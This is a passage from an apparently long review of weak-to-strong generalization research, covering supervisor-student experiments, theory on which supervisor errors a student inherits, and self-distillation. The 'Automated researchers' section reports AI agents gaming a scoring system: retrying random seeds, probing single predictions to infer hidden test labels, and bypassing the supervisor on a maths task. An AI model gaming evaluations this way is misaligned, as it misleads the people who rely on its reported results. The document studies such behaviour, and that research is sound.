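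In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic, partly because future models may be able to predict what a human rater would say without a hint.

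Letting supervisors label only easy questions, where they may make fewer mistakes, had mixed results. Large models trained on the easier examples of language tasks often did well on the full range. Models trained on correct answers to easy chess puzzles improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Replications and failures

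Later studies have confirmed the basic effect with openly available models. The research group EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. Unlike in the earlier OLMo2-13B example, the untrained students were less accurate on average than their supervisors (75.1% versus 79.2%). Training raised the students' average to 82.5%, compared with a ceiling of 86.3%. These averages correspond to a PGR of 46%. Students gained more on tasks where their errors had differed more from the supervisor's before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Adjusting for differences in accuracy weakens the correlation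 to −0.35. These gains may shrink as models become more capable, since more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

The benefit of the confidence loss has been harder to reproduce. It beat plain training on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough to be chance. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also reports only a slight improvement. Both results are consistent with the original one, in which the benefits were large only when the gap between supervisor and student was much wider than EleutherAI could test. EleutherAI also used trained students to relabel their own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain, much like the later generations in self-distillation.

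*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested a wider gap, with GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model. It also tested a method that uses the supervisor's labels only for questions the student is unlikely to answer correctly. The student first learns to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, which again requires correct labels from another dataset. It then trains on its own answers to the questions it predicts it will get right, and on adjusted versions of the supervisor's labels for the rest. The table gives PGR in per cent. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests common sense in reading.

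| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The negative figure means the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2. With a better supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled PGR on the same dataset. An engineer without correct labels could not have known in advance which would happen.

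Supervisors can also be less effective than expected when the material is unfamiliar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. The student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. The researchers then trained students on a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels, starting with examples on which all the supervisors agreed and adjusting the weights during training. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the highest weight, although the training used no ground-truth labels.

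They also applied this method to preferences. Supervisors trained on which responses people find more helpful were used to judge which responses are more harmless. The new method improved on the best alternative by 33% across their preference tests, but it is limited to the supervisors available. If they all rate the more helpful response as the more harmless one, reweighting them won't correct the error.

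### Automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents searching for better training methods had achieved a much higher PGR on human preferences than anyone had with the original methods (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method reached 0.97, and the total cost was about $18,000.

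Several of the agents' methods use the student's own opinions to correct the supervisor's labels. One, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines this with the untrained student's view by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor prefers B. If supervisors are right 60% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability of A is

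(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The student then trains on a label that favours A, even though the supervisor answered B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the result is 0.31 and the label favours B. The method can estimate these reliabilities without correct labels, but only if the student's initial predictions are informative.

The agents did have indirect access to correct labels while they searched. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring system that returned the PGR on the test data. Wen and colleagues note that this effectively let the agents use the test set to choose methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others changed a single prediction and inferred the correct label from the change in score. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose the most common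 answer to each problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The researchers also ran a fairer test, using data that the agents had not used. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where the student's initial predictions were much less accurate. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for these tests but did not otherwise change them.

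They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which responses people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the student's initial preferences, which they say were too weak to correct the labels. If the student gives both responses a probability of 0.5, for example, the formula returns the supervisor's answer with its estimated reliability.

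The 0.97 result shows that a student trained by a weak supervisor can sometimes predict people's preferences almost as well as one trained on correct labels. It doesn't show how to find such a method without correct labels to score the attempts. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many scorable tasks could later help with tasks that are harder to score. The drop from mathematics to code and the failure on Sonnet 4 are reasons to doubt this, although a single trial of one method at that scale is not much evidence either way.

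## Which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students dropped a supervisor's random errors and kept most of the systematic ones. Theorists have since worked out more exactly when a student drops an error. Most of them study regression, in which each answer is a number, and define a model's risk as its average squared error on new inputs.

### When the gain equals the misfit

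*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a model as a simple function applied to a fixed set of internal features. Pretraining supplies the features, and fine-tuning adjusts only how they are combined. A student can therefore represent only some functions of the input.

Suppose the true score of a software report is +10 if it is accurate and −10 if it isn't. A supervisor adds 3 points for a reassuring tone and subtracts 3 for a blunt one. The supervisor also adds 4 points if the report's file number is even and subtracts 4 if it is odd. If accuracy, tone and file number are unrelated, the supervisor's risk, or average squared error, is 3² + 4² = 25.

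The student's features record accuracy and tone but not file numbers. Training finds the combination of these features closest to the ratings, and that combination is the true score plus the 3-point tone error. The student's risk is therefore 9.

The general argument works the same way. Let f be the truth, g the supervisor's labels and s the trained student's outputs, and let ‖a − b‖² be the average squared difference between a and b. Training projects the labels onto what the student can represent, which means that s is the closest function to g that the student can produce. The remainder g − s must be uncorrelated with everything the student can represent, because otherwise the student could use the correlation to get closer. If the student can represent the truth, it can also represent its own error, s − f. The remainder is then uncorrelated with that error, so the squares add up as they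 do for the sides of a right-angled triangle:

‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖g − s‖²

The left side is the supervisor's risk, and the first term on the right is the student's. Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit, which is how far the student remains from the labels it trained on. The student's gain over its supervisor equals the misfit. In the example, the gain is 25 − 9 = 16, which is the square of the file-number error. If the tone error were 4 points and the file-number error 3, the supervisor's risk would still be 25, but the student's would rise from 9 to 16.

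This equality holds when the student can represent every weighted sum of its features. Charikar and colleagues also proved that the gain is at least as large as the misfit for any convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every blend of any two of its members. They tested this with a network pretrained on molecules, which learned to predict properties such as solubility from the labels of much smaller networks. The gains were close to the misfits, with similar results for language models that graded school essays and French reviews of public services.

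A large misfit means a large gain only when the student has the better features. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the supervisor had the better features, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened when they gave both networks very little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better features. In this theory, a student's strength therefore depends on the quality of its features rather than its size.

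The result is discouraging for supervisors with biased values, because the student fully inherits any error it can represent. A language model can represent a preference for a reassuring tone, so a student trained by a supervisor with that preference inherits all of it.

### Why an accurate supervisor can be a poor teacher

Li and Cai extended this analysis to several supervisors, and to students that can't fully represent the truth. The student's risk is then the error it inherits plus the part of the truth its features can't represent. Its gain is the error it drops minus that same part.

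The table applies this to four supervisors of the student in the example, which can represent the whole truth.

| Supervisor | Tone error | File-number error | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 116 | 16 | 100 |

Supervisor C is more accurate than supervisor A but trains a worse student. Supervisor D's student improves on its supervisor by far the most, yet it is no better than C's student. Charikar and colleagues suggested looking for supervisors with large misfits, but D's case shows that this can favor a supervisor for errors that don't affect how good its student is.

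Li and Cai prove that a supervisor's accuracy does not, in general, determine the student's. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This also matters when combining supervisors, because standard methods give little weight to a supervisor with large errors, even if the student would have inherited almost none of them.

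It isn't clear how often this matters in practice. Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were strongly structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly.

In experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. For these teachers, that single measure of accuracy was enough to predict the student's performance. But the teachers shared an architecture and a source of training text, which probably made their errors similar. Even among these teachers, past a certain point, more accurate ones produced worse students, apparently because their outputs were harder for the students to match.

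### What unlabelled data can't reveal

An engineer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, by comparing the student's outputs with the supervisor's. If the student can represent the truth, the misfit equals the student's gain over the supervisor, but the student's remaining risk is still unknown. With a misfit of 16, for example, that risk could be 9 or 900.

To choose among students trained by different supervisors, Charikar and colleagues propose taking the one with the smallest difference between its supervisor's risk and the student's misfit. This rule picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. But calculating the supervisor's risk requires correct labels, so the rule can't be used for tasks that nobody can evaluate.

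If the student may be unable to represent the truth, it can be impossible to tell even whether it does better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai show this with two imaginary worlds. In both, every input has three unrelated features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. A supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v, so the trained student outputs 2u + z. The two worlds differ only in the right answer.

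| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The student drops v from the labels in both worlds. This makes the student worse in the first world, where v was correct, and better in the second, where v was a mistake. An engineer without correct labels would see the same inputs, ratings and student in both worlds. So any method the engineer uses to decide whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it uses.

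A few correct labels can fill the gap, because the missing information is a single number. If q = g − s is the part of the labels that the student dropped, then

gain = average of g² − average of s² − 2 × average of (f × q)

Only the last term depends on the truth. In this example q is v, and the formula gives 6 − 5 − 2 × (average of f × v). The product f × v is always 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second, so one error-free label would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

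Real labels are noisy, and the number needed grows as the noise increases and as the gain approaches zero, but not with the number of features the student has. In Li and Cai's simulations, answering 256 such questions at once took about 100 correct labels when the questions were duplicates and 749 when they were unrelated.

A random sample of correct labels may still miss rare cases. If a supervisor goes badly wrong on a kind of report that makes up 0.1% of the total, a random sample of 500 reports has a 61% chance of including none of that kind.

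Comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not which errors they share, such as a preference for a reassuring tone. Adding supervisors therefore can't replace correct labels, and those labels would expose a shared bias only if they came from someone who didn't have it.

### Too few labels and too many

A large language model can probably represent almost any error its supervisor makes, so something other than limited capacity must stop it from copying them all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a shortage of labels can be enough to stop it, even when the student and teacher have the same capacity.

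In the first model, teacher and student are linear regressions with the same features. The teacher trains on noisy labels, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs for new inputs. Both fit their training labels perfectly, without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. When many sets of weights fit equally well, training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

In a version with two weights, half of all inputs are (3, 1), half are (3, −1), and the right answer is the first number. The teacher has learned the correct weight of 1 on the first number and a spurious weight of 2 on the second, so its risk is 4.

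| Inputs the teacher labels | Student's weights | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 9.00 |
| (3, 1) only | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.50 |
| (3, −1) only | 0.3 and −0.1 | 4.42 |
| Both | 1 and 2 | 4.00 |

With no labels the student learns nothing, and with two it copies its teacher exactly. With one label its average risk is 3.46, which is lower than the teacher's. One label doesn't determine both weights, and the preference for small weights favours the first number because it is larger, which happens to be where the true weight lies too.

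The same thing happens with more features. Once there are as many teacher-labelled examples as features, the student copies the teacher exactly. With fewer examples, it keeps more of the teacher's solution in directions where the inputs vary a lot and less in the others, much as self-distillation shrinks weak patterns. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the correct and mistaken parts of the teacher's solution shrink by the same proportion, and the student can't outperform the teacher.

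Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated a case with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 examples. At moderate noise, the student overtook its teacher with about 38 teacher-labelled examples. When the variation among the inputs was spread a little more evenly across directions, about 17 were enough. After doubling the size of the noise in the first case, they found that the student did better than its teacher with one or two examples, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more. In all cases the student's advantage has to disappear by 400 examples.

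In their second model, the teacher and student have different random features. The student can then outperform its teacher only if it has more features. If there are fewer examples than student features, the number of examples must again fall within a limited range. If there are more examples than student features, the student needs a minimum number of examples, and any beyond that only help.

Language models show the upper end of this pattern. Busbridge and colleagues found that students beat their teachers only when teacher-labelled text was limited. With more text, even much larger students converged on the teacher. The experiments don't identify the cause, so the agreement with the linear model is suggestive at most. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect convergence. It proves that, for a broad family of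 losses, the difference in performance between student and teacher grows no faster than the square root of their disagreement. A student that fits unlimited labels perfectly therefore performs at its teacher's level.

Collecting more labels from a flawed supervisor can make a good student worse. But limiting the number of labels mainly protects the student from errors in weak directions, as self-distillation does.

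### Other conditions for a gain

Correct labels on similar examples can also prevent a student from copying an error. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". This rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, but a student whose features reflect meaning will place that review close to "a horrible waste of time", which the supervisor labels correctly, and can't easily give the two different labels.

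A condition called expansion requires wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours. The student must also usually give neighbouring examples the same answer. A student that copied one of the supervisor's errors would then get many of the correctly labelled neighbours wrong too, which raises the training loss. Errors that cluster together don't meet the condition. For example, if a supervisor overrates nearly all reassuring reports, an overrated report's closest neighbours are mostly overrated too.

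*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a related way for a student to learn something its teacher can't. Suppose the teacher can recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail. It correctly labels photographs that show both, and a more capable student can learn about tails from those. The student can then classify photographs that show only a tail, on which the teacher has to guess. When data were plentiful, the student in the paper's model reached almost zero error on new examples while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's wrong labels. In the paper's experiments, when training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose back close to the teacher's.

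Early stopping is another way to keep a gain. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied it in networks with random features, where a wide student learns from a narrow teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated the student's error at every stopping time in the same setting. A student that never stops training reproduces its teacher. One that stops early can at best reduce its risk to about the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always answering zero has a risk of 1. If the teacher's risk is 0.1, the student's could be about 0.01, but not much lower.

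The best time to stop training depends on how complicated the truth is. If the truth has both simple and complicated parts, they may need different stopping times, in which case the student improves less.

In two other explanations, the student has an advantage from the start. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Moniri and Hassani (2025) show that a student can outperform an under-regularised teacher by using stronger regularisation. Xue and colleagues (2025) and Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the gain to differences between the student's and teacher's features. According to Oliveira and Paquette, Dong and colleagues found that the student inherits the teacher's random error in directions that both models represent, and reduces it in the others.

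A supervisor's error is likely to disappear if the student can't represent it, learns it slowly, or sees similar examples that contradict it. None of these applies to a consistent preference for reassuring reports, so the student is more likely to inherit it.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

Fine-tuned language models don't satisfy several of these theorems' assumptions. The misfit result of Charikar and colleagues applies to squared error, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, but the exact version still needs a convex set of functions, which real classifiers don't have. Because of the softmax, averaging two students' probabilities usually gives predictions that no single student of that type could produce.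 Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore also analyse blends of several students, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumptions of convexity and that the student can represent the truth. In their version, the gain is at least the misfit minus a correction. The correction is zero when the student's outputs match the average outputs of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Such a student has averaged out the chance effects of any one teacher's training, but it would still inherit any error that all of those teachers share.

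They also fine-tuned every parameter of GPT-2 and Qwen models on weak labels and split the students' loss into variance, which comes from chance differences between training runs, and bias, which remains after averaging over the runs. Bias was much larger, and most of the improvement in larger students came from reducing it. This is a problem for explanations like Dong and colleagues', which rely on the student removing its teacher's random error, because they address the smaller part of the loss.

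Most of the other theorems assume that the student is a linear model or that its features stay fixed, but full fine-tuning changes the features. That may matter less than it seems, since *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that kernel regression approximately describes how language models change during fine-tuning. Even if the approximation is good, the misfit equals the gain only if the student's features can represent the truth.

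Which of the supervisor's errors a student language model inherits depends on its pretraining. The theorems describe how a student uses its features, but most take those features as given. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a more complete account would have to explain how pretraining shapes them.

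## Latent ability and where a student's gains come from

A pretrained student might outperform its supervisor because it could already do the task and only needed the labels to identify which task to do. Burns and colleagues lean towards this view, and subtitled their paper "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision". If this were the whole explanation, weak supervision could bring out what the student learned in pretraining but couldn't add to it. The student could then learn what its supervisor intended only if it already represented that intention in some form.

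### Telling elicitation from teaching

A gain is elicitation if the student could have given the better answers before training, with a suitable prompt or enough attempts. It is teaching if those answers depend on information that the student lacked and the training supplied. A gain can be partly elicitation and partly teaching.

Repeated sampling can help distinguish a student's latent ability from what it learned from the teacher. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@128 above 99%, so training that raises its success rate to 60% may only have made an existing ability more reliable. It is better evidence of teaching if a student starts solving problems that it had failed in hundreds of attempts. A few failures prove little, since a model with a 10% success rate fails 16 times in a row about 19%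 of the time. Sampling is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because guessing soon produces a right answer.

Researchers can also repeat the training without the information in question. If a student improves when its teacher sees worked solutions, they can train a second student whose teacher sees only the problems. The difference in the students' performance shows how much the solutions contributed. Another option is to use students with no pretraining, which have no latent ability to elicit.

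### Weak labels as pointers

Burns and colleagues tried few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of labelled examples in a model's prompt and leaves its parameters unchanged. On a set of language tasks, prompting the largest students with five weakly labelled examples worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on all the weak labels, or better, though not as well as fine-tuning with the confidence loss. Five flawed labels can't contain much information about science or common sense, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

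The researchers also measured how salient the correct answer was inside the student, meaning how easily a simple method could extract it. A linear classifier trained on the student's internal activity with correct labels reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained the same kind of classifier, it reached 78%, so training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to extract. This fits elicitation, but it doesn't rule out teaching, because most of the weak labels were right and the student could have learned something new from them.

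*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* turns the idea of elicitation into a theory. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of latent concepts, each of which is a different way of responding:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₖ P(answer | question, concept k) × P(concept k | prompt)

Examples in the prompt change the second factor, the weight given to each concept, but not how well the model responds for a given concept. A weak supervisor's examples can therefore be useful even if many of them are wrong, as long as they point to the right concept.

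In one example, the researchers wanted a strong model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon-7B, answered in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 answered the same question with other answers of this kind in its prompt. It kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. Answers like this one can serve as better training labels.

Direct fine-tuning on the weak answers went less well. When the researchers asked a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied like a pirate and gave no rhymes, whereas the original model had listed "conduct" and "construct". In the theory, a fine-tuned student is a compromise between its supervisor and its former self. If W is the supervisor's squared bias, S is the untrained student's, and η is the strength of the pull towards the untrained student, the fine-tuned student's expected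 squared error is at least

W/(1 + η)² + S × η²/(1 + η)²

If W and S are both 1, the minimum is 0.5, at η = 1. Blending two biased models reduces the error but can't remove it.

Asking the student for new answers avoids the problem only if the student already has the right concept, which the theory assumes. The theory shows how elicitation could work, but it can't show that nothing else happens in real models. The examples also have to distinguish the right concept from competing ones. If raters have favoured reassuring software reports, their examples may fit the concept of a reassuring reviewer better than that of an accurate one.

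### What pretraining contributes

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining is necessary in one mathematical model of weak supervision. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the right answer depends only on how far the input lies along one direction, which the student has to find. The student takes one training step per example, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d. The direction is hard to find because the answer has no overall linear or quadratic trend along it.

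A student that starts from a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.001 if d is a million. In the limit of large d, such a student makes no progress, even with correct labels. It therefore can't match its supervisor, whose direction is at least partly right.

The researchers model pretraining as a search for the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, training on weak labels moves the student closer still. The student stops improving at a distance that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. The theorem's bound on the squared distance includes a term proportional to the square of that bias.

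The random-start student fails even with correct labels, so its failure reflects the difficulty of learning a hard task from limited data and isn't specific to weak supervision. For the three example functions the researchers worked out, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function. A student that close has already learned most of the answer in pretraining. In the researchers' simulations, students could succeed from up to about 50 degrees away.

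They also tested language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labelled which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages, including the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later students did, and their accuracy then levelled off.

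A student's accuracy was closely related to how well a linear classifier could extract the target concept from the pretrained model (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data). This is partly because the researchers froze each pretrained model and trained only a linear layer on top, so no student could learn new internal features from its supervisor. The experiment shows that this kind of weak supervision needs good features, but it couldn't test whether a supervisor can teach a student new ones.

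Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in other mathematical models, students can outperform their supervisors without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation. They limit their claim about pretraining's central role to large language models.

### Students that start from random weights

Image classifiers are clear counterexamples to the idea that students gain only by using abilities they already have. Born-again networks start from random parameters and can beat teachers with the same architecture. Furlanello and colleagues also trained DenseNet-90-60 students, again from random parameters, on the outputs of Wide-ResNets, most of which were much less accurate than a DenseNet. The table gives test error on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The ceiling on performance is 17.69%, the error of the same DenseNet trained on correct labels.

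| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 30.05 | 24.93 | 0.41 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 25.32 | 18.49 | 0.90 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 20.88 | 17.52 | 1.05 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.08 | 16.79 | 1.65 |

The students could not recognise anything before this training, so they learned the task from it. Two of them exceeded the ceiling, although each of their teachers was less accurate than a DenseNet trained on correct labels.

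However, most of the born-again teachers made almost no mistakes on the training images, and their students trained on those same images. A teacher that got 25% of the test images wrong could therefore still have given its student almost entirely correct labels. In that case the DenseNet had few errors to overcome, and its better architecture explains much of its lead. The most likely exception is the smallest teacher, which had only 0.38 million parameters and may well have mislabelled many training images. Its student recovered the smallest share of the gap.

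These results refute the general claim but provide little evidence about whether students without pretraining can correct a supervisor's mistakes. The early-stopping results of Medvedev and colleagues are more relevant because their students had no pretraining.

### Self-distillation with extra context

In 2026, several research groups developed a form of self-distillation that makes the source of a student's information easier to study. Teacher and student are the same language model, but the teacher has extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution or an error message. Training proceeds as follows:

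1. The student answers a question.
2. The researchers add a solution, or feedback on the student's answer, to the teacher's prompt.
3. The teacher goes through the student's answer and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student never sees the extra text.

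This is called on-policy self-distillation, because the student trains on answers that it wrote itself. If x is the question, c the extra text and y the student's answer, the loss is

Σₜ KL( P(next token | x, y up to t) ‖ P(next token | x, c, y up to t) )

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q. It is zero when they match. The teacher's side stays fixed during each step, so that the teacher doesn't drift towards the student and ignore the extra text.

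In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gave a lower probability to the part of its answer that included n. If the probability of a token in that part fell from 0.9 to 0.1, training would strongly discourage that token while leaving most of the answer alone.

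They compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how the answer scored against other attempts. On science and tool-use questions, self-distillation reached 70.2% accuracy and GRPO reached 66.6%. These tasks provided no written feedback, so they gave the teacher the student's successful attempts instead. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO.

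The programming students also outperformed their initial teachers. In the table, the first column of figures shows the model's accuracy before training, when it was given the extra text. The second shows the student's accuracy after training, without that text. All figures are percentages.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and failed tests | 32.5 | 39.9 |
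| A correct solution by the student | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

The teacher normally improves during training because it shares the student's parameters. But a student whose teacher kept its original parameters still reached 48.8%. Even a frozen teacher receives new test results and new correct solutions in each round, which probably explains how the student could exceed its starting level.

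The gain in programming ability may be narrower than these scores suggest. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the LiveCodeBench runs used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. Training used only half of the hidden tests, so students couldn't pass simply by fitting the tests they had seen. But on four unrelated benchmarks, the average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4.

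Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of teaching in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They made questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Before this training, the model got none of the questions right. After self-distillation, it answered 89% with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. A model with the relevant article in its prompt scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the model scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning.

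The untrained model could not have produced those facts from any prompt that didn't contain them. The method still relied on a latent ability, because the teacher had to understand and use the text in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation was worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, four points better for one with 7 billion, and seven points better for one with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to make a model reason step by step if it didn't already do so.

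When the training covered skills instead of facts, the trained model kept its advantage at pass@k for every k up to 128. By the sampling test, training had done more than make the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

Students also copied habits that made sense only for the teacher. Some began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The researchers mostly removed this habit by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

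### Confidence copied without the knowledge behind it

Kim and colleagues found a more harmful version of the same problem in mathematics. They gave a reasoning model 100 problems that it could sometimes solve. Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the prompt included a full solution, which left little reason to express doubt, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and about 9 such words.

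The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without a solution in view. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a broader set of problems. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Written without a solution | 51.0 | 90.9 |
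| Written with a solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The third model had learned to write as if it had been given the solution, so it did less of the checking needed to find one. On-policy self-distillation did less damage but still lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40% in relative terms when the teacher was given full solutions. The drop was smaller when the teacher was given only the short written solution, without the reasoning.

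To test whether the missing doubt was a cause, Kim and colleagues penalised words such as "wait" during GRPO training. Accuracy fell there too, though by less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment where four models trained on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four got worse on AIME 2024, and one fell from 50% to 30%. The competition has only 30 problems, so some of the other drops amount to two to four problems.

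These findings seem to conflict with those of Hübotter and colleagues, whose students gave shorter answers and became more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to variety in the tasks. The chemistry questions came from only six types of problem, whereas the mathematics training used about 14,000 different problems and the tests contained new ones. In their own experiments, self-distilled students learned quickly from up to 128 problems but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Doubt is probably unnecessary on familiar problems but needed on new ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, also attributes the problem to the kind of extra information used, not to self-distillation itself. It rates information as riskier the more that information presupposes the solution.

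### New information and imitation alone

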